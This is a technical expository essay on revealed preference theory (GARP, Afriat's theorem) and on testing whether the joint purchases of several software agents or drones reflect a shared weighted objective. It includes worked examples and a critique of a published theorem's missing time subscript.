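# Inferring a shared objective from the joint choices of several AI agents

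## The question, and the test for a single agent

A test for a shared objective checks whether the choices of several interacting agents could have come from the group maximising one function. The agents may be members of a household, radars in a network or computer programs. The observer sees their choices and the constraints they face, but not what they want. Most of the method comes from revealed preference theory, in which economists infer preferences from purchases. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace the theory to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. Engineers have since adopted the method, and Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks*, use it to work out how a radar could tell whether the drones it tracks are coordinating.

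Suppose a company runs several software agents that buy hours of computing time and batches of data queries from outside suppliers. Prices change from day to day. An observer has only the price list and the purchase log, and can't see the agents' instructions, the messages between them, or any description of what each agent is for. Could a group with a single goal have made these purchases?

To make that precise, call the full record of who bought what on a given day the *joint choice*. The *price vector* $p$ lists what one unit of each good costs that day (signal-processing papers call it the probe). Each agent $i$ has a *utility* $U^i$, a function that gives a higher number to purchases the agent likes better, and a *member weight* $\mu^i$, a non-negative number that multiplies this utility; economists say Pareto weight. The *common objective* is the weighted sum of the utilities. The agents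 have a *shared budget* $B$ if a single limit applies to the total cost of everyone's purchases. The hypothesis is then that on each day $t$ the joint choice solves

$$\max_{x^1,\dots,x^M}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\mu^i\,U^i(x^i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_t\cdot\sum_{i=1}^{M}x^i\ \le\ B_t,$$

where $x^i$ is the bundle that agent $i$ gets (its hours and its batches) and $p\cdot x$ is what bundle $x$ costs at prices $p$. The weights may stay fixed across days or change from one day to the next, and these are different hypotheses.

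To see what the weights do, suppose one agent wants only computing time, another wants only data, and each agent's utility is the logarithm of the amount it gets. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the group spends two thirds of its budget on computing time whatever the prices. If the budget is 6, an hour of computing time costs 1 and a batch of data costs 2, the group buys 4 hours and 1 batch. If the prices are swapped, it buys 2 hours and 2 batches. With equal weights, it would spend half its budget on each.

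Weighted sums are useful here because of their link with efficiency. A joint choice is *Pareto-efficient* when no feasible alternative makes one member better off without making another worse off. As Snow and Krishnamurthy set out, every joint choice that maximises a weighted sum with strictly positive weights is Pareto-efficient. If the utilities are concave, meaning roughly that each extra unit is worth no more than the last, then every Pareto-efficient choice also maximises some weighted sum, though some of the weights may be zero. This is a fairly thin notion of coordination, because it doesn't require the agents to want the same thing.

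One day's purchases can never refute the hypothesis, because they always fit if all the weight is on one agent whose utility peaks at the observed choice. The hypothesis becomes testable only with data from several days at different prices, since the same utilities have to account for every day. How much it then rules out is easiest to see with a single agent, where the problem has a complete solution that the group tests reuse.

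### Revealed preference and GARP

On day $t$ an agent faces prices $p_t$ and buys bundle $x_t$. If another bundle $y$ would have cost no more at those prices, the agent could have bought $y$ but chose $x_t$. Economists then call $x_t$ *revealed preferred* to $y$, and *strictly* revealed preferred if $y$ would have cost less. In the strict case, the agent could have bought $y$ and a little extra with the money left over, so if it prefers more to less, it must strictly prefer $x_t$ to $y$.

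These comparisons chain together. If $x_1$ is revealed preferred to $x_2$, and $x_2$ to $x_3$, then $x_1$ ranks at least as high as $x_3$, even if $x_3$ was too expensive on day 1. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out any chain that leads from a bundle back to itself and includes a strict comparison. An agent that maximises a utility cannot produce such a chain, because some bundle's utility would have to be greater than itself. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that comparing days in pairs is enough when there are only two goods. With three or more goods, a contradiction may appear only in a longer chain.

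The following record fails the test. On day 1, an hour costs 1 and a batch costs 2, and the agent buys no hours and 3 batches, written (0, 3). On day 2, an hour costs 2 and a batch costs 1, and the agent buys (3, 0).

| | Cost of (0, 3) | Cost of (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, prices (1, 2) | 6, bought | 3 |
| Day 2, prices (2, 1) | 3 | 6, bought |

Each day the agent paid 6 for its bundle when the other day's bundle would have cost 3. Its choice on day 1 reveals a strict preference for (0, 3) over (3, 0), and its choice on day 2 reveals the reverse. No utility function that increases with quantity fits both choices.

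The condition that utility rises with quantity excludes agents that are indifferent between all bundles. Such an agent maximises its (constant) utility whatever it buys, so if it were allowed, every possible record would be consistent with utility maximisation. The usual way to exclude these agents is to assume local non-satiation, which means that near any bundle there is another that the agent prefers.

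An agent with a consistent objective can also violate GARP if it can buy only whole units. In an example from Dziewulski and colleagues, an agent buys one unit of the first good at prices (3, 2) and one unit of the second at prices (2, 3). It chooses the more expensive good each time, which violates GARP. But both choices are optimal for an agent that cares only about the number of units, because a budget of 3 buys one unit of either good and no more. The violation disappears if the agent can spend its change on a divisible good, even one the observer never sees. A software agent that buys queries in large packs, from a budget that expires at midnight, could therefore look inconsistent even when it is choosing sensibly.

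### Afriat's theorem

That utility maximisers satisfy GARP is easy to show. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the surprising half, that any finite record satisfying GARP could have come from a utility maximiser. In the form now standard, his theorem makes three conditions equivalent. One is that the record satisfies GARP. Another is that some continuous, increasing and concave utility accounts for every choice in it. The remaining one is that there exist numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t>0$, a pair for each observation, such that

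$$u_s\ \le\ u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)\qquad\text{for all } s,t.$$

These are the Afriat inequalities. Here $u_t$ stands for the utility of the bundle the agent bought on day $t$, and the multiplier $\lambda_t$ stands for the utility that one more unit of budget would have added that day.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand derive the inequality as follows. A concave function lies on or below its tangents, so the utility of $x_s$ is at most the utility of $x_t$ plus the slope at $x_t$ times the step from $x_t$ to $x_s$. If an agent maximizes its utility within its budget and buys some of every good, each good's marginal utility is proportional to its price, so the slope at $x_t$ is $\lambda_t p_t$. Substituting this slope into the bound gives the inequality.

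In the failing record, the cost difference $p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$ is $3-6=-3$ in both directions, so the inequalities become $u_2\le u_1-3\lambda_1$ and $u_1\le u_2-3\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0\le -3(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which no positive multipliers can satisfy.

When a solution does exist, it yields a utility function directly:

$$U(x)=\min_t\ \bigl[\,u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)\,\bigr].$$

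Each day contributes a flat, upward-sloping surface, and the value of $U$ at any bundle is the height of the lowest surface there. This function explains the purchases. Any bundle $y$ that the agent could have afforded on day $t$ cost no more than $x_t$ that day, so the day-$t$ term gives $U(y)\le u_t$. The Afriat inequalities ensure that $U(x_t)=u_t$, so no bundle the agent could have afforded has higher utility than the one it bought.

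The hard part is proving that GARP implies the numbers exist. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives a short induction for records without ties in cost. GARP guarantees that on at least one day, every other bundle in the record cost more than the one bought. Otherwise, one could keep moving from each day's purchase to another that was cheaper at that day's prices, eventually forming a cycle that GARP forbids. One can solve the inequalities for the other days first, then add this day back by choosing its $u$ low enough to satisfy the inequalities that involve the other days' prices, and then its $\lambda$ high enough to satisfy those that involve its own. In practice, a computer can check GARP for $N$ observations in a number of steps that grows as $N^3$, or pass the inequalities to a linear-programming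 solver as $N^2$ constraints on $2N$ unknowns.

GARP is both necessary and sufficient for a record of choices to be consistent with utility maximisation. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) therefore concludes that if an agent passes, no other test of the same data could show that it is not maximising utility. The paper proposes such checks for evaluating and training language models. The theorem also implies that if any non-satiated utility function fits the record, a continuous, increasing, concave one does too. With ordinary linear budgets, then, no finite set of purchases can reveal that the agent's actual utility function lacks those properties.

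### Why the answer is a set of utilities

If the agent instead buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 4) at prices (2, 1), it spends 6 each day, and each day the other bundle would have cost 9, so the record contains no contradiction. With both multipliers set to 1, the Afriat inequalities require only that $u_1$ and $u_2$ differ by at most 3.

If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are both 0, the constructed utility for $h$ hours and $b$ batches is the smaller of $h+2b-6$ and $2h+b-6$, and the agent is indifferent between its two purchases. If $u_1=0$ and $u_2=3$, the utility is the smaller of $h+2b-6$ and $2h+b-3$, and the agent prefers the second purchase. Swapping the two values makes it prefer the first. Both observed purchases are optimal under all three functions, so two days of data cannot distinguish between them.

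More days would narrow the range, but some ambiguity would remain however much data there was. Choices depend only on how a utility ranks bundles, so doubling or cubing it changes nothing an observer could see. Krishnamurthy concludes that a point estimate of the utility, such as a least-squares fit, is not useful here and that the analyst should keep the whole set of utilities that fit the data. The analyst can still use this set to predict purchases at new prices, by finding those that keep the extended record consistent with GARP. Some analysts pick one representative function, for instance from the centre of the solution set, but the choice is a convention and adds no evidence. In a group, doubling one member's utility and halving its weight leaves the common objective unchanged, so a member's weight has no meaning until the scale of that member's utility is fixed.

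Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to ask the same question about behaviour over time, where each action changes the situation the agent faces next. They look for a reward that would make the observed sequence of actions the best one available. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) mentions IRL as one approach to inferring preferences from behaviour. Classical IRL assumes that the agent is optimising and estimates the reward, whereas a revealed-preference analyst first checks whether any utility function fits the behaviour.

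### How badly a record fails

GARP either holds or fails, and a long record from a real agent will often violate it somewhere. The most common measure of how badly a record fails is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. It relaxes the definition of revealed preference so that $x_t$ counts as preferred to $y$ only if $y$ would have cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the agent spent. Lowering $e$ removes comparisons, starting with those where $y$ would have cost nearly as much as the agent spent. The index is the highest $e$ at which no contradictions remain. In the failing record, the rejected bundle cost 3 and the agent spent 6, so the contradiction persists until $e$ falls to 0.5, which is the index.

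Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index as a measure of wasted money. At 0.5, whichever well-behaved utility function we assign the agent, there is at least one day when it could have done equally well for about half of what it spent. At 0.95, we can choose a utility function for which the agent never wastes more than about 5 per cent on any day. The failing record is therefore very bad. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5, now an old model, averaged above 0.997 on budget tasks in four domains, better than human subjects in comparable designs. However, those tasks involved only two goods and fairly few budgets.

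The index is flawed because it can equal 1 even when GARP fails, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the agent buys (0, 3) at prices (1, 2) as before, but (2, 2) at prices (2, 1). On day 1 the bundle (2, 2) would have cost 6, the same as the purchase; on day 2 the bundle (0, 3) would have cost 3, half as much. GARP fails, but the index is 1 because any reduction in $e$, however small, removes the tie and breaks the loop. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random from a continuous distribution removes the problem with probability one, provided that the agent spends its whole budget and treats each day separately. Federico Echenique has also criticised common interpretations of the index, while Polisson and Quah see no difficulty once it is read in terms of cost. Their reading seems clear enough, but it is still hard to tell from a single number for a whole record which days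 cause the violations.

### Power

A pass should also be compared with how often an agent with no preferences would pass. Suppose such an agent has 6 to spend each day, at prices (1, 2) on day 1 and (2, 1) on day 2, and picks a point at random along each day's budget line. The two lines cross at (2, 2). The picks contradict each other only if the first falls on the third of the day 1 line that was affordable on day 2, and the second falls on the third of the day 2 line that was affordable on day 1. This happens one time in nine, so the random agent passes 89 per cent of the time. The test's power, which is the probability that it rejects data the hypothesis did not produce, is only 11 per cent against this agent.

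Budget lines that never cross are even worse, because every behaviour passes the test. If relative prices barely move while the budget grows, the purchase on the richer day was unaffordable on the poorer one, so no loop can form. *Positively-homogeneous Konus-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (2015) paired recorded consumption from Hungarian trade statistics with random prices, which destroys any relation between the two. GARP had very low power on these data, and the paper advises against using it to study the structure of demand. That advice seems too sweeping, because the fault lies with the budgets, and an observer who controls the prices can choose budgets that cross.

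Random choices are much less likely to pass a consistency test that covers more decisions. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) tested experimentally whether people treat simultaneous decisions separately or together. Random choices passed one consistency check on a single pair of decisions about 9 per cent of the time, the same kind of check on all the pairs at once 0.05 per cent of the time, and the full test about once in ten million tries.

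The standard practice is therefore to compare the observed pass rate with that of simulated random choosers facing the same budgets. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) credits the idea to Gary Becker in 1962 and its use for measuring power to Stephen Bronars in 1987. The benchmark pass rate depends on how the choices are simulated. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019), the methods included picking uniformly along the budget line and resampling real subjects' choices, and between 23 and 68 per cent of the simulated records satisfied GARP, depending on the method. Uniform random choice is also a rather easy benchmark to beat. A program that mechanically spends half its budget on each good will pass on any set of budgets, because an agent maximising the sum of the logarithms of the two quantities would buy the same amounts.

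## What theory proves when every member's choices are visible

Suppose the observer sees the prices and the bundle $x_t^i$ that each agent $i$ buys on each day $t$. The group spends its whole shared budget, so $B_t$ is the total cost of the agents' bundles on day $t$. Afriat's inequalities extend from one agent to a group in two ways, depending on whether the member weights may change from day to day. The two versions differ by a single superscript, but the same purchases can satisfy one and violate the other.

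### Changing weights

The weaker hypothesis is that each agent keeps the same utility throughout, while the group may favour different agents on different days. On day $t$ the joint choice maximises $\sum_i \mu_t^i U^i(x^i)$ within the budget, where the positive weights $\mu_t^i$ now carry a subscript for the day. Some set of concave, increasing utilities and positive weights fits the record exactly when every member's own purchases satisfy GARP. Equivalently, each member has its own utility numbers and its own multipliers that solve

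$$u^i_s\ \le\ u^i_t+\lambda^i_t\,p_t\cdot(x^i_s-x^i_t)\qquad\text{for all } s,t.$$

To see why every member has to pass, suppose that on some day an agent preferred another bundle that cost no more than its own. The group could have swapped that bundle in and left everyone else's unchanged, raising the weighted sum while staying within budget. So if the joint choice maximises the sum, each member's bundle is the best available for the money the group spent on that member. Each member then looks like a single agent with a private budget, and its record satisfies GARP.

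For the other direction, suppose every member passes. Afriat's construction gives each one a utility with $U^i(x^i_t)=u^i_t$, and with $U^i(y)\le u^i_t+\lambda^i_t\,p_t\cdot(y-x^i_t)$ for every bundle $y$. Give member $i$ the weight $1/\lambda^i_t$ on day $t$. Dividing each member's bound by its multiplier and adding up gives, for any alternative bundles $y^i$,

$$\sum_i \frac{U^i(y^i)}{\lambda^i_t}\ \le\ \sum_i \frac{U^i(x^i_t)}{\lambda^i_t}+p_t\cdot\Bigl(\sum_i y^i-\sum_i x^i_t\Bigr).$$

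The last term is the difference in total cost. It is zero or negative for any alternative the group could afford, so no affordable alternative has a higher weighted sum than the observed choice, which completes the proof.

The weight $1/\lambda^i_t$ also makes economic sense, because the multiplier measures how much one more unit of money is worth to the agent. A group that maximises a weighted sum moves money between members until one more unit would add the same amount to the sum whoever gets it. At that point $\mu^i_t\lambda^i_t$ is equal across members, so an agent to whom extra money is worth little must have a high weight.

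Krishnamurthy states the result in this form, with weights indexed by time, and credits it to *The Revealed Preference Approach to Collective Consumption Behaviour* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2011). His version also allows for an observer who sees only part of what each member got. When the observer sees every bundle, his version reduces to one GARP test per member.

Passing the test is equivalent to being consistent with Pareto efficiency on every day, provided that the utilities are concave and increasing and that every member gets something. Efficiency alone guarantees only non-negative weights, but *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) proves in a short lemma that the weights are positive under these conditions. A member with zero weight adds nothing to the weighted sum, so the group could increase the sum by spending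 that member's share on someone with positive weight. Any member who gets something must therefore have positive weight. The lemma finds the weights separately for each day, so they can differ from one day to the next.

The condition applies to each member's choices separately, so agents that have never exchanged a message will also pass if each is consistent on its own.

### Fixed weights

If the weights stay the same every day, they can be folded into the utilities by writing $V^i=\mu^i U^i$. The group then maximises the plain sum of the $V^i$. When these functions are concave, the standard Lagrange argument gives each day a positive number $\Lambda_t$, the value of one more unit of the shared budget. The observed joint choice also maximises

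$$\sum_i\bigl[V^i(x^i)-\Lambda_t\,p_t\cdot x^i\bigr]$$

with no budget limit at all. This expression splits into one piece per member, so each member's bundle must maximise its own piece. Comparing the bundle from day $t$ with the same member's bundle from day $s$ gives

$$v^i_s\ \le\ v^i_t+\Lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x^i_s-x^i_t)\qquad\text{for all } i,s,t.$$

The multiplier no longer has a superscript because all members share one multiplier per day. Conversely, if such numbers exist, the adding-up argument from the changing-weights proof works with every weight set to 1. The test is still a linear program, but it no longer breaks into separate problems. With $M$ members and $N$ days, it must find $MN$ utility numbers and $N$ shared multipliers together.

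Hal Varian published inequalities of this form in 1983 to test whether one consumer's utility is additively separable, for instance a function of food plus a function of clothing. The group problem becomes his problem if we treat an hour for agent A and an hour for agent B as different goods that always have the same price.

The shared budget ties the multipliers together. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2026) studies how to choose the rules of a game so that self-interested players end up maximising the sum of their utilities. Its test sets every weight to 1 but still gives each agent its own multipliers. This is consistent with the result above because each agent in that setting has its own constraint, and separate constraints have separate multipliers. If each agent's utility also depends only on what it gets itself, the sum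 splits into a separate problem for each agent, and changing the weights would change nobody's choice.

Adding the fixed-weight inequalities over all members gives Afriat inequalities for the group's totals, so a group with fixed weights must satisfy GARP when the observer treats it as a single buyer.

That last conclusion doesn't depend on concave utilities, or even on a weighted sum. It holds whenever the group maximises a fixed function of the whole joint choice that increases with quantity. The cost of a joint choice depends only on the totals, so if the group could have afforded another day's totals with money to spare, it could have afforded that day's joint choice and a little extra, and it must prefer what it actually chose. These preferences cannot form a cycle, so the totals satisfy GARP. Conversely, if the totals satisfy GARP, Afriat's theorem gives an increasing function of the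 totals that the group could have been maximising. GARP on the totals is therefore the test for a common objective in the broadest sense, whatever role the members' own utilities play in it.

### A group whose priorities shift

Two software agents buy hours of computing time and batches of data from one budget of 8. Bundles list hours first, then batches.

| | Prices (hour, batch) | A gets | B gets | Total | Total cost |
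|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | 8 |
| Day 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) | 8 |

Each agent passes GARP, because a violation would require conflicting preferences from both days, and each agent's choices reveal a preference on only one. On day 1, A's bundle cost 3 and its day 2 bundle would have cost 4, so its choice that day reveals no preference between them. The same is true of B on day 2, when its bundle cost 3 and its day 1 bundle would have cost 4.

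The group's totals fail the revealed-preference test. On day 1 the group spent 8 on (3, 2) when (2, 3) would have cost 7, and on day 2 it spent 8 on (2, 3) when (3, 2) would have cost 7. Each day it rejected a cheaper alternative that it chose on the other day.

The multipliers show where fixed weights break down. A's day 2 bundle costs 1 more than its day 1 bundle at day 1 prices, and its day 1 bundle costs 2 less than its day 2 bundle at day 2 prices. Its two inequalities are

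$$u^A_2\le u^A_1+\lambda^A_1,\qquad u^A_1\le u^A_2-2\lambda^A_2,$$

and adding them gives $\lambda^A_2/\lambda^A_1\le\tfrac12$. For B the corresponding inequalities are

$$u^B_2\le u^B_1-2\lambda^B_1,\qquad u^B_1\le u^B_2+\lambda^B_2,$$

which give $\lambda^B_2/\lambda^B_1\ge 2$. Between the two days, the value of an extra unit of money at least halves for A and at least doubles for B. No shared multiplier can do both. A group with fixed weights would have moved some of the budget from A to B on day 2.

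Changing weights explain the record without difficulty. One solution gives A multipliers of 2 and then 1, with utility numbers 1 and 3, and gives B multipliers of 1 and then 2, with utility numbers 3 and 1. For $h$ hours and $b$ batches, Afriat's construction turns these into

$$U^A=\min(4h+2b-5,\ h+2b-2),\qquad U^B=\min(2h+b-2,\ 2h+4b-5).$$

The weights are the reciprocals of the multipliers, so B counts twice as much as A on day 1 and half as much on day 2. The weighted sum is 3.5 on each day, and no other way to spend 8 gives a higher sum.

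Because the totals fail, no fixed objective that rises with quantity could have produced these purchases. This rules out a fixed weighted sum, and also any such objective in which the agents care about each other's bundles. If the group was maximising anything, its objective changed between the two days.

### Common objectives that are not weighted sums

Conversely, a group can pass GARP as one buyer even when one of its members fails. The failing agent from the single-agent test bought (0, 3) at prices (1, 2) on day 1 and (3, 0) at prices (2, 1) on day 2. If a partner buys (3, 0) on day 1 and (0, 3) on day 2, the group's total is (3, 3) on both days, at a cost of 9 each time. The group passes because identical totals can't contradict each other. But since the first agent still fails, no weighted sum of the members' own utilities fits the record, whether the weights are fixed or changing.

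The choices do fit the objective of a planner who wants equal amounts of computing time and data and does not care which agent holds them. Such a planner would buy (3, 3) on both days and could divide the purchases among the agents in any way. This is a problem for using the member tests on software agents. A team that works for one goal may pass work around so freely that each agent's own purchases look senseless. The member tests would reject such a team because they assume that each agent's utility depends on its own bundle. An observer who suspects this kind of team should look at the team's total purchases.

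Passing both tests, on each member and on the totals, is not enough to guarantee fixed weights. If B's purchases in the shifting-priorities example are tripled to (6, 3) and then (3, 3), while A's stay the same, the budgets become 18 and 14. Both agents still pass, since multiplying one agent's bundles by 3 changes none of its comparisons. The totals, now (7, 4) and (4, 5), pass as well. The group could have afforded (4, 5) on day 1, when it would have cost 13, but not (7, 4) on day 2, when it would have cost 15. Fixed weights with concave utilities still fail, because tripling B's bundles doesn't change its condition on the multipliers. B still needs a ratio of at least 2, and A needs a ratio of at most ½.

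A fixed objective can explain these purchases all the same. Keep $U^A$ as before, let $U^B$ be the smaller of $2h+b-8$ and $2h+4b-17$, and suppose the group maximises

$$\min\bigl(\tfrac12U^A+U^B+15,\ \ 5U^A+\tfrac52U^B\bigr).$$

Both observed choices are optimal under this function, which never changes. It puts more emphasis on B when B is doing well and more on A when resources are short. An analyst who fits a separate weighted sum to each day's choice would report that the group had changed its weights. So a change in the fitted weights is evidence of a change in the group's aims only if the totals also fail GARP. Otherwise, the group may have had the same aim throughout, but one that isn't a weighted sum.

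For a single agent, assuming a concave utility doesn't limit which choices can be explained, but for a group with fixed weights it does, as the tripled example shows. Suppose B gets utility 10 once it has at least (6, 3), 9 once it has at least (3, 3), and nothing otherwise, while A gets 3 once it has at least (1, 2), 2.5 once it has at least (1, 1), and nothing otherwise. A very small bonus for every extra unit keeps both utilities increasing. With equal, fixed weights, the group's best purchases are exactly the ones in the tripled record. Thresholds like these are plausible for software agents, which may need a certain amount of computing time to finish a job and get little from anything less. A failed fixed-weights test therefore rules out only the combination of fixed weights and concave utilities. If the totals fail as well, as they do when B's purchases are not tripled, no choice of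 utilities can make fixed weights fit the record.

### A missing subscript in a published theorem

The multi-agent paper that proves the lemma about positive weights runs the two tests together. Theorem 1 of Snow and Krishnamurthy asserts that two statements are equivalent. One is that concave utilities and a single fixed set of positive weights make every observed joint choice optimal under a shared limit. The other is that there are utility numbers and multipliers, with a separate multiplier for each member and observation, that solve the inequalities of the changing-weights test. (The utilities also have to increase with quantity, as the paper's definition of a coordinated system requires. Constant utilities would make the first statement true of any record.)

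Fixed weights imply the member-specific inequalities, because dividing a shared multiplier by a member's weight gives that member's own multiplier. The converse is false, and the two agents with the budget of 8 are a counterexample. Dividing all their prices by 8 makes the total cost 1 on both days, which is the limit the theorem uses. After the multipliers given earlier are multiplied by 8 to match, they and the utility numbers are all positive and satisfy every inequality. But the totals fail GARP, so no fixed weights can fit. This counterexample is derived here and does not come from a published correction.

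The proof printed under the theorem is a citation to an earlier conference paper, *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow, Krishnamurthy and Sadler, 2022). That paper defines coordination using weights with a subscript for the time step, so its Theorem 1 is the changing-weights result. For the proof, it refers readers to an appendix by the economists Cherchye and colleagues. *Statistical Detection of Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2023) restates the theorem with one fixed set of weights and cites the earlier proof unchanged. Snow and Krishnamurthy's tutorial on drone networks also uses fixed weights, while Krishnamurthy's monograph, from the same year as the tutorial, keeps the time subscript.

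Restoring the subscript corrects the theorem, and most of the papers' results that depend on it still hold. The inequalities remain a valid test of whether the group could have been Pareto-efficient on every occasion, which is what the title of the 2025 paper describes. A failed test still rules out fixed weights. The bound on false alarms in the papers' detector for noisy data also holds, since it needs only the implication that is true. But passing the test doesn't establish that the group had one fixed set of weights. The papers' simulations could not have revealed this problem because they use the same weights at every step.

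The error affects prediction. According to the paper's corollary, the utilities reconstructed from the inequalities explain the record under the fixed-weight objective. But with the utilities $U^A$ and $U^B$ constructed above and equal weights, the best plan for day 1 spends 7 of the 8 on A, whereas the group spent 3. Other fixed weights could match day 1, but none match both days. The paper also offers a more cautious procedure, which traces out the efficient responses to a new price vector over all possible weights. Its forecast is much vaguer because it doesn't commit to one set of weights.

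### Whether weights reveal a leader

Snow and Krishnamurthy suggest a further use for the weights. After reconstructing the utilities, the observer sets a new price vector, watches how the group responds, and looks for the weights that make that response optimal. From these weights, the observer could tell which agents have priority, which they say can lead directly to conclusions about leadership roles or a hierarchy within the group.

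However, choices reveal only how an agent ranks bundles, as the same paper notes in a footnote, so the units of the agent's utility are arbitrary. In the example with the budget of 8, multiplying A's utility numbers and multipliers by 10 preserves every inequality but divides A's weights by 10.

| Units of A's utility | Weights of A and B, day 1 | Weights of A and B, day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As first constructed | 1 : 2 | 2 : 1 |
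| Multiplied by 10 | 1 : 20 | 1 : 5 |
| Divided by 10 | 5 : 1 | 20 : 1 |

The leader changes in the first row, B leads throughout in the second, and A leads throughout in the third. All three rows describe the same purchases, and the data don't favour any of them. An analyst who reports the leader is therefore reporting whichever of many valid solutions the software returned.

If the weights are fixed, as in the 2025 theorem, the data provide no information about them, because the choices depend only on the products of weight and utility. For any positive weights an analyst proposes, dividing each $V^i$ by the proposed weight gives utilities that explain the record equally well. Observing the response to a new price vector doesn't help, since that response depends on the same products.

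The earlier example of two agents with logarithmic utilities and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 shows how easily this can mislead. Rewriting the first agent's utility as four times the logarithm of its hours changes the weights to 1/3 and 2/3 but leaves the group's purchases the same.

When the weights change, the observer can still tell that the group shifted its priorities towards A, and roughly how strongly, but not which agent had priority on either day. In every row of the table, whatever the units, the ratio of A's weight to B's quadruples between the two days. This is the smallest increase possible under any concave utilities, because the weights on each day are inversely proportional to the multipliers, and A's multiplier at least halves while B's at least doubles. Even without concavity, A's relative weight must rise for any utilities that increase with quantity.

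To compare levels, the observer needs units from a source other than the choices. If the operator's documentation shows that both agents' rewards are in dollars of profit, a weight of 2 against 1 means that the group gives up two dollars of the lower-weighted agent's profit to gain one dollar of the other's. Without such information, the observer can normalise, for instance by setting each agent's utility to 0 at its worst observed bundle and 1 at its best. The resulting weights are comparable only if moving from worst to best matters equally to both agents, and the purchases provide no evidence that it does.

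Measuring spending avoids the problem of units. The observer can read directly from the log that A's share of the budget rose from 3/8 on day 1 to 5/8 on day 2. But a large share may only mean that an agent's job needs expensive inputs.

Even if utilities were measured in agreed units, the weights would show how much each member's utility counts, not who decides. A lead drone might divert most of a shared power supply to its scouts because the mission depends on what they see. It would then be maximising a sum that gives the scouts the large weights, so an observer would need the command messages to find out which drone was in charge.

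## Other explanations for a passed test

The two software agents that spent 8 a day between them passed the changing-weights test, but they could have done so without sharing an objective. Suppose A's owner gave it an allowance of 3 on day 1 and 5 on day 2, B's owner gave it 5 and then 3, and each agent bought whatever it liked best. With the utilities constructed earlier, they would have made exactly the same purchases. A's fitted weight would then have risen only because its allowance did, not because a group had shifted its priorities towards A.

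### Independent agents

Agents also pass the changing-weights test whenever they each maximise their own utility on their own budget at common prices. Each agent's purchases then satisfy GARP, which is all the test checks.

The outcome is also Pareto-efficient, by the first welfare theorem. A bundle that made one agent better off would cost more than its allowance. A bundle that left any other agent no worse off would cost at least as much as what that agent bought, since an agent that could get something equally good for less would have bought that and a little extra. Any such improvement would therefore cost more than all the allowances combined. Common prices are enough to make the outcome efficient, even if the agents don't know about each other.

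Snow and Krishnamurthy claim more for their test in their 2025 paper on drones, where they write that it lets an analyst determine whether the drones are actively coordinating or whether "independent, uncoordinated policies" could explain their responses. The test can't distinguish the two. They recognise that drones which each maximise their own utility would act independently, and they couple the drones through a joint limit on how precisely the radar can track the whole fleet. But that limit appears only in the definition of coordination. The analyst checks the inequalities for each drone separately, so a fleet in which every drone kept to its own limit would pass.

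The paper defines coordination as Pareto efficiency. The test does detect this, but agents with no connection to each other can also be coordinated in this sense. The paper's simulations don't reveal the problem because their uncoordinated drones choose manoeuvres uniformly at random. Independent drones with sensible goals of their own would have been much harder to distinguish from coordinated ones.

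The fixed-weights test is more demanding, but some independent agents pass it too. Consider trading programs that each maximise profit. If $U^i$ is agent $i$'s revenue in dollars, its purchase on day $t$ must earn at least as much profit as its day $s$ purchase would have earned at the same prices:

$$U^i(x^i_s)-p_t\cdot x^i_s\ \le\ U^i(x^i_t)-p_t\cdot x^i_t.$$

Moving the costs to one side gives the fixed-weights inequality with every multiplier equal to 1. The agents can value a dollar differently, as long as each agent's valuation stays constant, because the analyst can rescale the utilities until the valuations match. Rival firms that take prices as given will therefore look like one firm maximising total profit.

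An analyst can check for this by testing whether the inequalities have a solution with the same multiplier every day. If they don't, the agents aren't all valuing money at constant rates. But agents on tight budgets can also pass. Two strangers with allowances of 4 and 2, one wanting only computing time and the other only data, would buy exactly what the group with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 bought in the first example of a common objective. More generally, independent agents pass the fixed-weights test if their allowances stay in constant proportion and each agent scales its purchases with its allowance. A company that gives each program a fixed percentage of the daily budget could easily produce such a record by accident.

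### Nash equilibrium and potential games

The agents so far have cared only about their own purchases. If they share a server or an airspace, each one's choices affect the others, and independent behaviour may no longer be efficient. Game theorists model such behaviour as a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint choice in which no player can do better by changing only its own action. Galambos (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, calls a record Nash rationalizable if some set of preferences makes every observed joint choice an equilibrium.

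On its own, this condition is very weak. If A's utility can depend on B's bundle in any way, then A can in effect have a different utility on any two days when B buys different things, so A's choices on those days can't contradict each other. Deb proves in *Interdependent Preferences, Potential Games and Household Consumption* that the general model imposes few restrictions on records of prices and purchases. Checking those restrictions is also hard. Galambos shows that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all large records.

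In a *potential game*, a single function, called the potential, rises when a player's change of action benefits that player and falls when the change hurts that player. In an exact potential game, the potential changes by the same amount as the player's utility. Krishnamurthy shows that a game with smooth utilities is an exact potential game if the effect of player B's action on player A's marginal gain equals the effect of A's action on B's marginal gain.

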